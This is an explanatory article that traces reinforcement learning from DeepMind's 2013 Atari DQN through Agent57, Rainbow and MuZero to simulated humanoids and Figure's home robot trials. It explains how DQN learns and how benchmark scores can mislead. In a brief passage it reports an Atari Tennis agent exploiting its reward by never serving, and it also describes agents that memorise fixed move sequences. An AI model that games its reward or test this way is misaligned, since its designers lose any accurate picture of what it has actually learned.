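# From Atari games to simulated physics and real robots: how AI got there and how to judge the pace

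## The basic terms for comparing game agents, simulated bodies and robots

Machine-learning researchers train programs through practice or examples instead of writing every rule by hand. These programs may control the ship in an arcade game, a simulated human body or a real robot arm. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program built at the London company DeepMind that learned seven games for the Atari 2600 home console from the screen image. By September 2026 the Californian company Figure was testing humanoid robots that tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in homes new to them, as Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

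People often summarize this history by saying that AI went from Space Invaders to real robots in little more than a decade. Jack Clark (2023), in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, described a similar progression to the United Nations Security Council, from Space Invaders to fusion reactors. AI has indeed played Space Invaders and controlled real robots, but what this shows about the pace of AI depends on how much harder the later tasks are and on what we mean by "better".

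### Observation, action and reward

An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. In Space Invaders, the player slides a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of descending aliens. The observation is the screen image, and the actions include left, right and fire. After each action, the game advances by a fraction of a second and the agent receives a new image and a reward, which is a number that measures how well things have just gone. This repeats until the game ends. Mnih and colleagues used the change in the game score as the reward, so it is positive when a shot hits an alien and zero when the score stays the same.

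An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. In all the work relevant here, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does this by trial and error. At first the ship moves and fires more or less at random. Some shots hit, and training shifts the network towards the actions that tended to come before points. Points can arrive long after the action that earned them, sometimes thousands of steps later, so RL trains the network to maximise the sum of future rewards. Later rewards are usually discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

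Imitation learning needs no reward. A person plays, the computer records every screen along with the button the person pressed, and training adjusts the policy until it gives the same button for the same screen. This is simpler and often works well, but small mistakes are known to lead to bigger ones. A small mistake takes the ship somewhere the human player never went, and because the recordings don't show what to do there, the next mistake is bigger. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) call these compounding errors in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own robot experiments at Google.

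Suppose a robot arm replaces the ship, and its task is to lift a block off a table. The observation becomes a camera image, perhaps with the current angles of the joints. The action becomes a set of numbers, one for each motor. The reward might be 1 if the block ends up in the air and 0 otherwise. Under RL, the arm tries different movements until it happens to lift the block, which can take a very long time because every failed attempt gets the same reward of 0. For imitation learning, a person steers the arm by remote control (teleoperation) while the computer records.

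The loop is formally the same for games and robots, which is why the jump from one to the other can look short. In every setting, the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) had to add a time limit to a few games in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, the software that turned Atari games into a standard test for agents. In Tennis, for example, an agent could avoid losing points indefinitely by never serving.

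### What makes one setting harder than another

The three settings are Atari games, simulated bodies and real robots. A simulated body exists in a physics engine, which is software that computes how bodies move and collide in small time steps.

Game agents and robots differ most visibly in the actions they can take. An Atari joystick has three positions on each of two axes and one button, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions, and the games in the 2013 study used between 4 and 18 of them. The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) simulate in *MuJoCo Playground*, has 29 degrees of freedom, and its policy sends new joint commands 50 times a second. These commands are continuous, but even if each joint had only three settings, there would be 3²⁹, or about 69 trillion, combinations.

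That number somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the network outputs 29 numbers directly without searching through the combinations, and nearby joint angles mostly have similar effects. Designers can also reduce the number of controls. When Zakka and colleagues had a real arm pick up a small block from camera images, they left the policy only three: movement along one horizontal line, movement up and down, and opening or closing the gripper. So a task on a real robot may involve fewer choices than an Atari game.

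The settings differ more in how fast they produce experience. Atari games run at 60 frames a second for a human player, and the software of Bellemare and colleagues could emulate them at up to 6,000, a hundred times real time. Zakka and colleagues measured about 106,000 steps a second while training a simulated G1 on one graphics processor. Each second of robot time takes 50 steps, so this is roughly 2,100 times real time, summed over many copies of the robot running in parallel. A real robot produces experience only in real time. It also keeps moving while the network computes, whereas an emulator can wait for the agent's choice. Ibarz and colleagues tested two of the leading algorithms of the time on simulated robots. Both learned efficiently when actions took effect immediately but failed when the researchers added a delay.

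Trials on a real robot are slow. Learning to walk by RL often takes tens of millions of samples, which Ibarz and colleagues equate to months of data collection on a robot. The simulated G1 learned to walk on flat ground in under 30 minutes on two graphics cards. Real robots also need supervision, and in most robot-learning experiments up to 2021, one person closely watched one robot. For QT-Opt, a grasping system from 2018, the Google team needed only one person for seven arms, but collecting the data still took a few months. The time and supervision required depend on the method, though. The same group later had a four-legged robot learn to walk from five minutes of its own data, by first learning a model that predicts how the robot moves.

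Games are also easier to restart than real-world tasks. The Atari software has a reset command and can save and restore the exact state of a game, but on a real table somebody has to put the block back. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of resets on training a simulated three-fingered hand to move an object to a target position. With resets, and with the object's exact position as input, training took about 200,000 samples. Without resets, it took about 500,000. With camera images as input and no resets, training never reached the required accuracy. Laboratories often avoid the problem by building a scene that more or less resets itself, such as a bin with tilted edges that keeps the objects within reach. This is sensible engineering, but a robot in an ordinary kitchen can't rely on such a setup.

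A game also comes with a score. A physics engine has none, but it tracks where everything is, so a person can write a reward from that information. For walking robots, Zakka and colleagues use a weighted sum, r = Σ wᵢrᵢ, with terms that reward matching the commanded speed and terms that penalise slipping feet, wasted energy and so on. On a real robot, the reward has to come from sensors. Researchers have fixed a sensor to a door to measure how far it opened, or compared camera images to check whether the gripper had picked something up. In the simulated hand experiment, Zhu and colleagues also replaced the hand-written reward with one that a network learned from examples of success. The number of samples needed rose from about 200,000 to about 700,000, even with resets and exact positions still available.

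Finally, failure can damage a real robot, whereas an agent that loses a ship in Space Invaders just restarts, and a simulated humanoid can fall a million times unharmed. According to Ibarz and colleagues, repeated falls quickly damage the robot, and the jerky movements of early training wear out its motors. Wear also changes the task. One grasping policy lost 5% of its performance within as few as 800 grasps because the gripper's fingers had degraded.

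A simulated humanoid resembles a real one in the number of its actions, but is much closer to an Atari game on the other five points. A film of a simulated body running over obstacles is therefore good evidence about control of many joints, but rather weak evidence about whether the same behaviour could have been trained on a real robot.

### Four meanings of progress

People who say that agents have improved may mean one of several things. An agent may score higher on the same test. It may need less experience to reach a given performance, which researchers call greater sample efficiency. Or it may handle a wider range of tasks, which can mean either that one trained policy does all of them or that the same method can learn any one of them when trained from scratch.

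The fourth meaning is greater reliability outside the laboratory, or how often the system works in places its designers did not arrange. Figure tried to measure this in September 2026 with a test it ran itself. Salvador reports that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, and that a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. That is a real advance on the 9% that Figure reports for a model trained without its data on human behaviour, but the robots still failed in more than four trials out of ten.

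An agent can do well in one of these senses and poorly in another. DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) describes the first agent to beat a human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. This was a landmark in range, because earlier agents had posted very high average scores while failing completely on a few games. But the agent needed a huge amount of experience. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues report in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) that it took 78 billion frames to pass the benchmark on every game, which is about 41 years of uninterrupted play at 60 frames a second. Their own agent met the same standard in 390 million frames, or about 75 days.

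Agents beat the benchmark on all 57 games in both 2020 and 2022, so that measure shows no progress, but the 2022 agent needed only one two-hundredth of the experience. Which measure matters more depends on the setting. Forty-one years of play is feasible in an emulator, which can run fast and in many copies. A single robot arm can't get 41 years of practice, so the 2022 result is more relevant to robots, even though it didn't increase the number of games on which an agent beat the benchmark.

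### Milestones from 2013 to 2026

The table gives eight dates but not how well each system did. It includes two kinds of system not yet defined. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness test for such models, cites examples from 2023 onwards. A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action, so it can serve as a simulator. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) presents Google's Genie 4, a world model that generates scenes a user can explore. The table's 2025 walking robot comes from Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

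| Date | Setting | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Atari games | DeepMind publishes DQN, trained on seven games | Mnih and colleagues |
| 2018 | Simulated bodies | Simulated robots learn to backflip | Ibarz and colleagues |
| 2018 | Real robots | QT-Opt learns to grasp objects from camera images | Ibarz and colleagues |
| March 2020 | Atari games | DeepMind publishes Agent57, trained on 57 games | *Agent57* |
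| 2023 | Real robots | Early vision-language-action models appear | *LIBERO-MOR* |
| March 2025 | Simulation to robot | Figure runs a walking policy trained in simulation on a humanoid | Figure |
| September 2026 | Real robots | Figure publishes tests of humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes | Salvador |
| November 2026 | Generated worlds | Google opens Genie 4 to subscribers | Rivas and Kumar |

Some robot results came before major results on games. Robot arms were learning to grasp from camera images two years before any agent had beaten the benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Robot learning is also older than the Atari work. Mnih and colleagues point to an earlier relative of their method, neural fitted Q-learning, which other researchers had already applied to simple real-world control tasks with purely visual input. Ibarz and colleagues cite work on learned walking from 2004. The "little more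 than a decade" in the popular sentence covers only the time since a famous result on games.

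## How the 2013 system learned to play Atari games from the screen

For each screen, DQN's neural network estimates how much reward will follow from each joystick action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training makes these estimates more accurate. Most of the system's parts already existed in 2013.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software built around Stella, an open-source Atari emulator. It provides the screen, the score and a signal that the game has ended, and it can also return the console's working memory, which is only 128 bytes. Mnih and colleagues did not give their agent this memory, so it had to work from the picture, as a human player does.

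Bellemare and colleagues built ALE to test methods that should work on many games. They tuned their own agents on five games and tested them on 50 others, because testing on the same five would have overstated how well the agents handled new games. One agent, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and far worse on the rest.

These early agents relied on hand-designed features. The simplest set divided the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each tile, giving 28,672 yes-or-no facts per screen. Training only had to find a weight for each fact, whereas in DQN it also finds the features. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls this end-to-end learning because no hand-designed features are used to get from the pixels to the joystick action.

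### From pixels to one number per action

An Atari frame is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 × 84 and cropped it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. This leaves 7,056 numbers per frame instead of about 100,000, which saves a lot of computation. They cropped to a square because the graphics-card code they used accepted only square images.

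The network's input is a stack of the last four processed frames, because a single frame doesn't show movement. In a still image from Pong, the ball may be moving towards the agent's paddle or away from it, and the best action depends on which.

| Layer | What it does | Size of output |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Four grey frames | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| First hidden layer | 16 filters, each covering 8 × 8 pixels, moved 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 16 |
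| Second hidden layer | 32 filters, each covering 4 × 4 positions, moved 2 at a time | 9 × 9 × 32 |
| Third hidden layer | 256 units, each connected to everything in the layer before | 256 |
| Output | One estimate for each action | 4 to 18 |

A filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. A filter that responds to an alien on the left of the screen also responds to one on the right, so the network doesn't have to learn the same shape twice. After each hidden layer, the network sets negative values to zero. The layer sizes imply about 680,000 adjustable weights, nearly all of them in the third hidden layer.

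Some earlier designs took both the screen and a candidate action as input, so the network had to run once for every action. DQN's network produces the estimates for all actions in one run.

### Playing, exploring and remembering

The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and the emulator repeats that action on the frames in between. Running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time as it could if it chose on every frame.

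The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and an agent that received only every fourth frame never received one with the lasers visible. Mnih and colleagues noticed this and used every third frame instead. It was the only setting they changed between games, but a person had to find the problem and fix it. Flicker is common on the Atari, which draws some objects only on odd or even frames. *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, describes a more general remedy, combining two neighbouring frames by taking the larger value of each pixel.

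At the start of training the estimates are useless, so the agent acts at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions falls steadily from 100% to 10%, and it stays there for the rest of the 10 million frames of training. Some actions remain random because an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might settle on a poor one early and never discover a better one.

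After each step, the agent records the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million frames. The agent then draws 32 records at random and uses them to adjust the network.

### The update

The quantity the network estimates is Q(s,a). It is the sum of discounted future rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The true values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

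Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount and s′ is the next situation. The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and E means the average over the possible random outcomes. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available next.

The equation lets a program learn from a single step without waiting for the game to end. The program plugs its own estimates into the right-hand side to compute a target, y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′), then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error, (y − Q(s,a))².

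Suppose a stored record from Space Invaders shows a shot hitting an alien, with a reward of 1. The discount is 0.99, the highest estimate for the next screen is 2.0, and the current estimate for the action taken is 2.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. The error is 0.48, and its square is about 0.23. The program then changes the weights slightly to move the estimate from 2.5 towards 2.98. If the game had ended on that step, there would be no future reward to add, so the target would be 1 and the estimate would have to fall.

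When the agent fires, some steps before the hit, it gets no immediate reward, so the target for firing is just 0.99 times the best estimate for the next screen. Once the estimates near the hit rise, the ones just before them rise too, and over many updates the value of the hit spreads back to the shot. Mnih and colleagues observed the result in Seaquest, a submarine game. The network's estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked when a torpedo was about to reach it, and dropped back once the enemy was gone.

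### What fails without these choices

Q-learning, the general method behind this update, converges on the right values if the program keeps a separate table entry for every situation and action. Atari has far too many possible screens for that. A neural network can apply what it learned from one screen to similar ones, but convergence is no longer guaranteed. In his tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Silver, one of DQN's developers, explains that the estimates can diverge, or grow without settling, because successive samples are correlated and because the targets move.

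Consecutive samples are correlated because one frame of a game looks much like the next. If the network favours moving left, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen, and nearly all the new training data comes from there. The network adjusts to that data and may lose some of what it had learned about the right. If it then starts to favour moving right, the data changes abruptly. Drawing steps at random from the replay memory reduces these swings by mixing many stages of many games. It also lets the program use each step in several updates.

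Replay requires a method that can learn from old actions, because earlier versions of the network chose most of the actions in the memory. Q-learning can do this because its target uses the best next action according to the current estimates, whatever the agent did next.

The targets move because they are computed from the network's own estimates. In the example above, suppose an update raises the estimate from 2.5 to 2.6. The next screen looks almost the same, so its best estimate may also rise, from 2.0 to 2.1. The new target is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.1 = 3.079, and the error has only fallen from 0.48 to 0.479. In a bad case, the estimate and the target both keep rising.

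The 2013 system had no separate protection against divergence, since it computed its targets with the current weights. Even so, Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their experiments, though they had no theory that guaranteed this.

One Atari game may give a single point for a success and another several hundred. Larger rewards produce larger errors, and so larger changes to the network's weights, which means a learning rate that suits the first game would be far too large for the second. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This clipping let them use the same learning rate for all seven games.

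### What already existed

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Gerald Tesauro had already combined reinforcement learning with a neural network in 1992, in TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. According to Parr, TD-Gammon at first worked from raw board positions and played about as well as an earlier program trained on expert moves. It reached the level of the best human players after Tesauro added carefully selected features and let it play a million games.

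For the next 20 years, researchers tried to repeat TD-Gammon's success on other problems and often failed, getting bad policies or weights that went to infinity. Attempts at chess, Go and checkers did worse, and many people concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push the program into a wide variety of positions. Most of the field went back to weighted sums of hand-designed features, which had better guarantees. This history largely explains why DQN impressed researchers so much, although Parr thinks surprisingly little had changed since TD-Gammon.

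Experience replay came from work on robots. Mnih and colleagues credit it to Long-Ji Lin's 1993 thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks*. Lin had also tested it in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* as one of three ways to speed up slow learning methods. Despite the thesis title, this work is evidence of early learning on simulated robots rather than physical ones, because a companion paper, *Scaling up Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Lin, 1993), describes tests in a physically realistic simulator.

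Neural fitted Q-learning ran on physical machines. Martin Riedmiller's 2005 paper, *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, presented it as a method that stores a system's transitions and reuses them to train a Q-network, so that it needs fairly few interactions. By 2008 it was controlling the speed of a toy car on a track, using the car's position as input, and by 2010 a version worked from raw images. Riedmiller later co-wrote the DQN paper.

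Neural fitted Q-learning goes through the whole stored data set at every iteration, so each iteration takes more computation as the data grows. A DQN update always uses 32 records, so the computation per update stays the same. The earlier work on images also used a separate network to compress each picture before learning from reward began. That network was trained without information about which details mattered for the task. In DQN, errors in the reward estimates shape every layer, so the filters can specialise in whatever helps to predict the score.

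### What the 2015 version added

In February 2015 the journal *Nature* published an extended version of DQN. DeepMind's announcement, *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), reports that it learned 49 games with the same network design and settings. DeepMind had chosen those settings by an informal search on five of the games, so the other 44 are the better test of whether the settings generalise.

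The main change to the algorithm was a separate target network. The program trains one copy of the network and uses a second copy, the target network, to compute the targets. The target network stays fixed except when the program occasionally copies the trained weights into it. Between updates, the target in the earlier example stays at 2.98 while the estimate rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so the error shrinks from 0.48 to 0.38, as it should.

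Training also lasted longer, at 50 million frames per game, a number that is easy to misread. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), an independent reconstruction, trained for 50 million steps of four console frames each. That is 200 million console frames, or almost 39 days of play at normal speed. Comparing DQN's use of experience with a later agent's therefore requires checking which kind of frame each paper counts. The reconstruction also confirmed that other people could reproduce the method. It scored somewhat higher than the original on Pong and Seaquest and lower on Breakout. The paper attributes these differences to a different optimisation algorithm and learning rate.

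DeepMind ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what they contribute. It trained agents on five games with and without replay and the target network, for 10 million frames each, and recorded the best average score that each reached. Parr's slides give the results:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
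| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay alone helped more than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest. In Breakout, an agent without replay learned almost nothing. Adding the target network to replay improved scores in all five games, by between about 20% in Enduro and 250% in Seaquest. These results fit those of the 2013 system, which learned stably with replay and no target network. Five games are a small sample, but the effect of replay is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

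Researchers took longer to find out why replay helps and how much of it an agent needs. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020), Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues found that a larger memory greatly improved some algorithms and did nothing for others. The difference depended mostly on whether the algorithm used n-step returns, which add up the actual rewards over several steps and then add an estimate of later rewards. Using these returns on old data without correction had no theoretical justification, but it worked. A later method breaks up correlated samples by running many copies of the agent in parallel, each at a different point in its game. Silver calls it a viable alternative to replay.

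Even with a target network, the estimates tend to be too high, because taking the maximum of several uncertain estimates favors those that err upward. If two actions are both worth 2.0 and the network estimates 1.8 and 2.2, the target uses 2.2. A later variant, Double DQN, reduces this bias by choosing the next action with the current network and evaluating it with the older one. The bias also makes a rising curve of predicted reward during training weak evidence that the agent is playing better. Mnih and colleagues used such curves in 2013 to show steady learning because the actual scores were very noisy.

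### The limits of DQN

DeepMind used the same method for all 49 games but trained a new network from scratch for each one. Hanna, in lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that the network trained on Breakout can't play Pong, although both games consist of hitting a ball with a paddle. Parr notes that even within a single game, adding irrelevant graphics to the screen can cause strange behaviour, and that there is some evidence of partly memorised solutions.

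Clipping can also lead the agent to choose a lower score. If it can hit either one target worth 200 points or two worth 10 points each, it will choose the two, because during training it receives a reward of 1 for every hit. It is maximising the number of scoring events, which in many games is similar but not identical to maximising the score.

DQN was also weak at planning far ahead, which Mnih and colleagues gave as the reason for its poorer results on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Its design makes such planning hard. At 15 decisions a second and a discount of 0.99, a reward one minute away counts for about 0.0001 as much as an immediate one. The stack of four frames covers only about a fifth of a second, so the network has no record of anything that left the screen before that. The agent also explores by taking random actions, which rarely produce a long sequence of correct moves.

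DQN could still learn some strategies that look far-sighted. In Breakout, as Kumaran and Hassabis describe, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and destroy bricks there. Its estimate of future reward rose from about 17 to 21 just before the ball broke through, so it had learned to predict the points that would follow. But each brick removed while digging the tunnel earns a reward, which makes the strategy much easier to discover than one rewarded only at the end.

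Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a series of underground rooms, offers few intermediate rewards. Bellemare and colleagues had already singled it out in 2012 as a game that needed planning far beyond what their methods could do. Search programs that could try out moves in the emulator before making them did no better at the game, so the difficulty was not specific to neural networks. *Learning to Play* lists it with Private Eye among the games that remained difficult between DQN and Agent57.

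## How to score game-playing agents across the years

A raw Atari score means little to someone who doesn't know the game. In Breakout 400 points is excellent, while in Space Invaders it is poor. Researchers therefore usually convert scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and a chosen human player is 100%. Kumaran and Hassabis give the formula for this human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

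An agent's percentage can rise because the agent plays better or because the researchers compared it with a weaker human player. In Space Invaders, both happened between 2013 and 2015.

### Space Invaders in 2013 and 2015

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues reported 179 points for random play, 581 for DQN and 3,690 for an expert human. DQN's normalised score was therefore 100 × (581 − 179) / (3,690 − 179), or 11.4%.

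The figures for the 2015 version are 148 for random play, 1,976 for DQN and 1,652 for a professional games tester. The same calculation gives 100 × 1,828 / 1,504, or about 121%. In 14 months DQN had apparently gone from about a ninth of human level to well above it, but the human score had also fallen by more than half. Scoring each agent against each human separates the two changes:

| | Against the 2013 expert | Against the 2015 tester |
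|---|---|---|
| 2013 DQN (581 points) | 11% | 29% |
| 2015 DQN (1,976 points) | 51% | 121% |

The score rose by 110 percentage points in total, partly because of better play and partly because the human used for comparison changed. With the 2013 expert as the baseline, better play accounts for 40 points and the change of human for 70. With the 2015 tester as the baseline, the split is 93 and 17. No single split is correct, because the two effects multiply. The ratios depend less on which human is used. Better play multiplied the score by a little over four, and the easier comparison multiplied it by about two and a half.

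Most of the improvement was real, but the 2015 agent beat the human only because that human was weaker than the 2013 expert. Measured against the 2013 expert, it would have reached about half of human level. It also had far more practice, with 200 million console frames compared with 10 million in 2013. Even if the 2013 figure counts only the frames on which the agent made a decision, the 2015 agent had more than six times as much practice.

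The two human scores come from different tests. The 2013 figure is the expert's median score after about two hours with the game. The 2015 figure is a tester's average score over around 20 games of at most five minutes each, played with the sound off after about two hours of practice. The five-minute limit lowers the score of anyone who can survive longer, but it may not explain the whole gap. In a later test with a 30-minute limit, the human score was even lower, at 1,465, although that test counted only points scored after a starting position partway into a game.

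In 2015, "human-level" meant reaching more than 75% of the tester's level. Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN did this in more than half of the 49 games. In Space Invaders, it meets that threshold when compared with the tester but not when compared with the 2013 expert.

### The same game after 2015

Later agents easily outscored both humans in Space Invaders. All the scores in this table predate 2025, so they show the history of the test but are little evidence of what current methods could do.

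| Agent | Score | Training frames | Test | Against the 2013 expert | Against the 2015 tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2013 | 581 | 10 million | Average over a fixed number of steps, 5% random actions | 11% | 29% |
| DQN, 2015 | 1,976 | 200 million | 30 games of up to 5 minutes, 5% random actions | 51% | 121% |
| Rainbow, 2017 | 18,789 | 200 million | 200 games of up to 30 minutes, each after a random number of idle moves | 530% | 1,239% |
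| Agent57, 2020 | 48,681 | Tens of billions | The agent's own controller picks one of 32 policies | 1,381% | 3,226% |

DeepMind's Rainbow agent combines six improvements to DQN that researchers had first tested separately. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) lists a DQN score of 1,692 for the same type of test. This is the cleanest comparison in the series because both agents trained on 200 million frames, so the elevenfold difference comes from the method, not extra practice. Agents with only one or two of the six improvements scored between 2,146 and 7,697. The best of these used prioritised replay, which draws most often on the stored steps where the network's prediction was furthest off.

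Hessel and colleagues also tested Rainbow from positions taken from a human expert's games. Its Space Invaders score fell by a third, to 12,629. An older agent called A3C, which learns from many copies of a game running in parallel, scored 15,731 in the same test. But A3C's median across all 57 games was 116%, against 153% for Rainbow. A single game is useful for showing how a score is calculated, but it isn't enough to rank methods.

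Agent57's score is higher again, but it trained on at least a hundred times as much experience as Rainbow, so the gap reflects both its method and its extra training. It was also designed for other games, in which rewards are rare or late. In Montezuma's Revenge, hundreds of actions may pass before the first reward. In Skiing, the only reward comes at the end, when the game adds five seconds to the player's time for every gate missed. To handle these games, Agent57 gives itself extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and trains 32 policies that differ in how strongly they seek novelty and how far ahead they look. A controller learns which policy to use.

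The policies with the longest time horizons use a discount factor of 0.9999. At that setting, a reward one minute away counts for about 91% as much as an immediate one, compared with about 0.01% for DQN.

Since then, the competition for higher scores has lost some of its interest. In 2025, John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, gave a talk on the work of Keen Technologies, an AI research company he founded. According to the company's *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, agents given hundreds of millions of frames now match or beat the top reported human scores in most of the games. Carmack sees room for improvement but isn't very interested in pursuing it.

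### Which human, and which average

How impressive these percentages are depends on the human used for comparison. *Agent57* acknowledges that the usual human scores may understate what people can do, and cites Toromanoff and colleagues, who argued in 2019 for comparing agents with human world records. A tester with two hours' practice is a competent beginner. If the reference were instead a champion with 500,000 points, Agent57's score in Space Invaders would drop from 3,226% to just under 10% for the same play.

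The human tester's score is a reasonable reference for whether an agent has learned to play at all. A claim that an agent is "superhuman" needs a comparison with the human record, since most people take the word to mean better than any human.

The formula also gives misleading percentages when the human barely beats random play or scores below it. In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 points in the 2015 test and the human tester scored 17,298. Dividing by that small gap turned DQN's 42,684 points into 2,539%. In the version of the test that starts from human positions, random play scored 20,452 points and the human only 15,641. This makes the denominator negative, so without some correction a better score produces a lower percentage.

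Games in which agents far outscore humans distort the mean human-normalized score. Across the 49 Atari games used in 2015, DQN's mean was 241% and its median 93.5%. Video Pinball alone contributed about 52 percentage points to the mean. Hessel and colleagues prefer the median for this reason, citing Atlantis, where agents score orders of magnitude higher than humans.

The median has the opposite weakness, because an agent can fail completely at many games without lowering it. Rainbow's median was 223%, yet it scored 384 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about 9% of the human's score. In Venture it scored 5.5 points against the human's 1,188.

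In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues recommended a compromise, the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median does, and one extreme score, such as Video Pinball's, can't dominate it. But it too can hide failures. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead using a learned model of the game, beat the human benchmark on 51 of the 57 games. If each game counts once, the lowest quarter contains 14 games, so the interquartile mean would discard all six of MuZero's failures.

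The choice of average can therefore determine which agent ranks best. Kapturowski and colleagues note that agents that plan in this way, including MuZero, held the highest means and medians on the 57 games but performed poorly at Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, another exploration game. Agent57 ranks above them by the number of games passed. Judging whether a method is general requires its worst results, or at least the number of games on which it scores above a stated level. Hessel and colleagues plot that number for five levels, from 20% to 500% of human performance.

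### Luck and memorised moves

An agent's scores vary from game to game and between training runs. In 2013 DQN averaged 581 points in Space Invaders but scored 1,075 in its best game. On the normalised scale, those scores are 11% and 26%.

Mnih and colleagues reported DQN's best game to compare it with HNeat, a method that evolves neural networks. HNeat beat DQN at Space Invaders with a score of 1,720, using a hand-built detector to find the objects on the screen. But it scored the same every time because it had found a fixed sequence of moves that worked. Mnih and colleagues doubted that such strategies would survive random disturbances.

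Fixed sequences work because the basic emulator has no randomness, so the same moves always produce the same game. The Keen Technologies notes point out that an agent can then learn from only the history of its own actions, without seeing the screen, but the slightest noise makes that agent useless.

One remedy, used in Rainbow's tests, is to begin each game with a random number of idle moves, but with a maximum of 30 this creates only about 30 different openings. Starting from positions taken from human play is a harder test. Hessel and colleagues treat the gap between the two results as a sign of how far an agent has overfitted to its own games. But part of Rainbow's drop from 18,789 to 12,629 has another cause, because the human and random scores also differ between the tests. When each result is normalised with the human and random scores from the same test, Rainbow falls from 1,239%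 to 971%, a drop of about a fifth instead of a third.

Machado and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, called sticky actions, in 2018. At each step, the emulator has a chance, usually 25%, of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. This randomness continues throughout the game, so a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. Sticky actions also make the task harder, so scores obtained with and without them aren't directly comparable.

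The number of training runs matters as much as the number of test games. Rainbow's 18,789 is an average over 200 games, but a single snapshot of the network played all of them, and Hessel and colleagues chose the snapshot that had scored best during training. The average shows how well that snapshot plays, but not what would happen if somebody trained Rainbow again from a different random start. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the training several times and report the spread, which takes a lot of computing time when each run lasts about ten days on one graphics processor, as Rainbow's did.

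### How much practice an agent needs

Researchers measure sample efficiency either by counting the frames an agent needs to reach a fixed target or by comparing agents' scores after a fixed number of frames.

Rainbow matched DQN's final median score after 7 million frames, or about 32 hours of play, whereas DQN had trained for 200 million. The number of frames needed to reach that score therefore fell by a factor of nearly thirty in four years or less.

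With a fixed target, the hardest game can determine the result. The 200-fold improvement over Agent57 that Kapturowski and colleagues report depends on when each agent reached the target in its last remaining game. Game by game, the improvement ranged from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing. The median, 35-fold, better describes the improvement on a typical Atari game.

The best-known test of the second type is Atari 100k. Each agent gets 100,000 steps of four frames in each of 26 games. That makes 400,000 frames per game, or an hour and 51 minutes of play, which is close to the 2015 tester's practice time and one five-hundredth of what DQN had. EfficientZero, from 2021, is related to MuZero but makes better use of limited data. BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", followed in 2023 in a paper with "human-level efficiency" in its title. Keen Technologies credits both with dramatic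 improvements.

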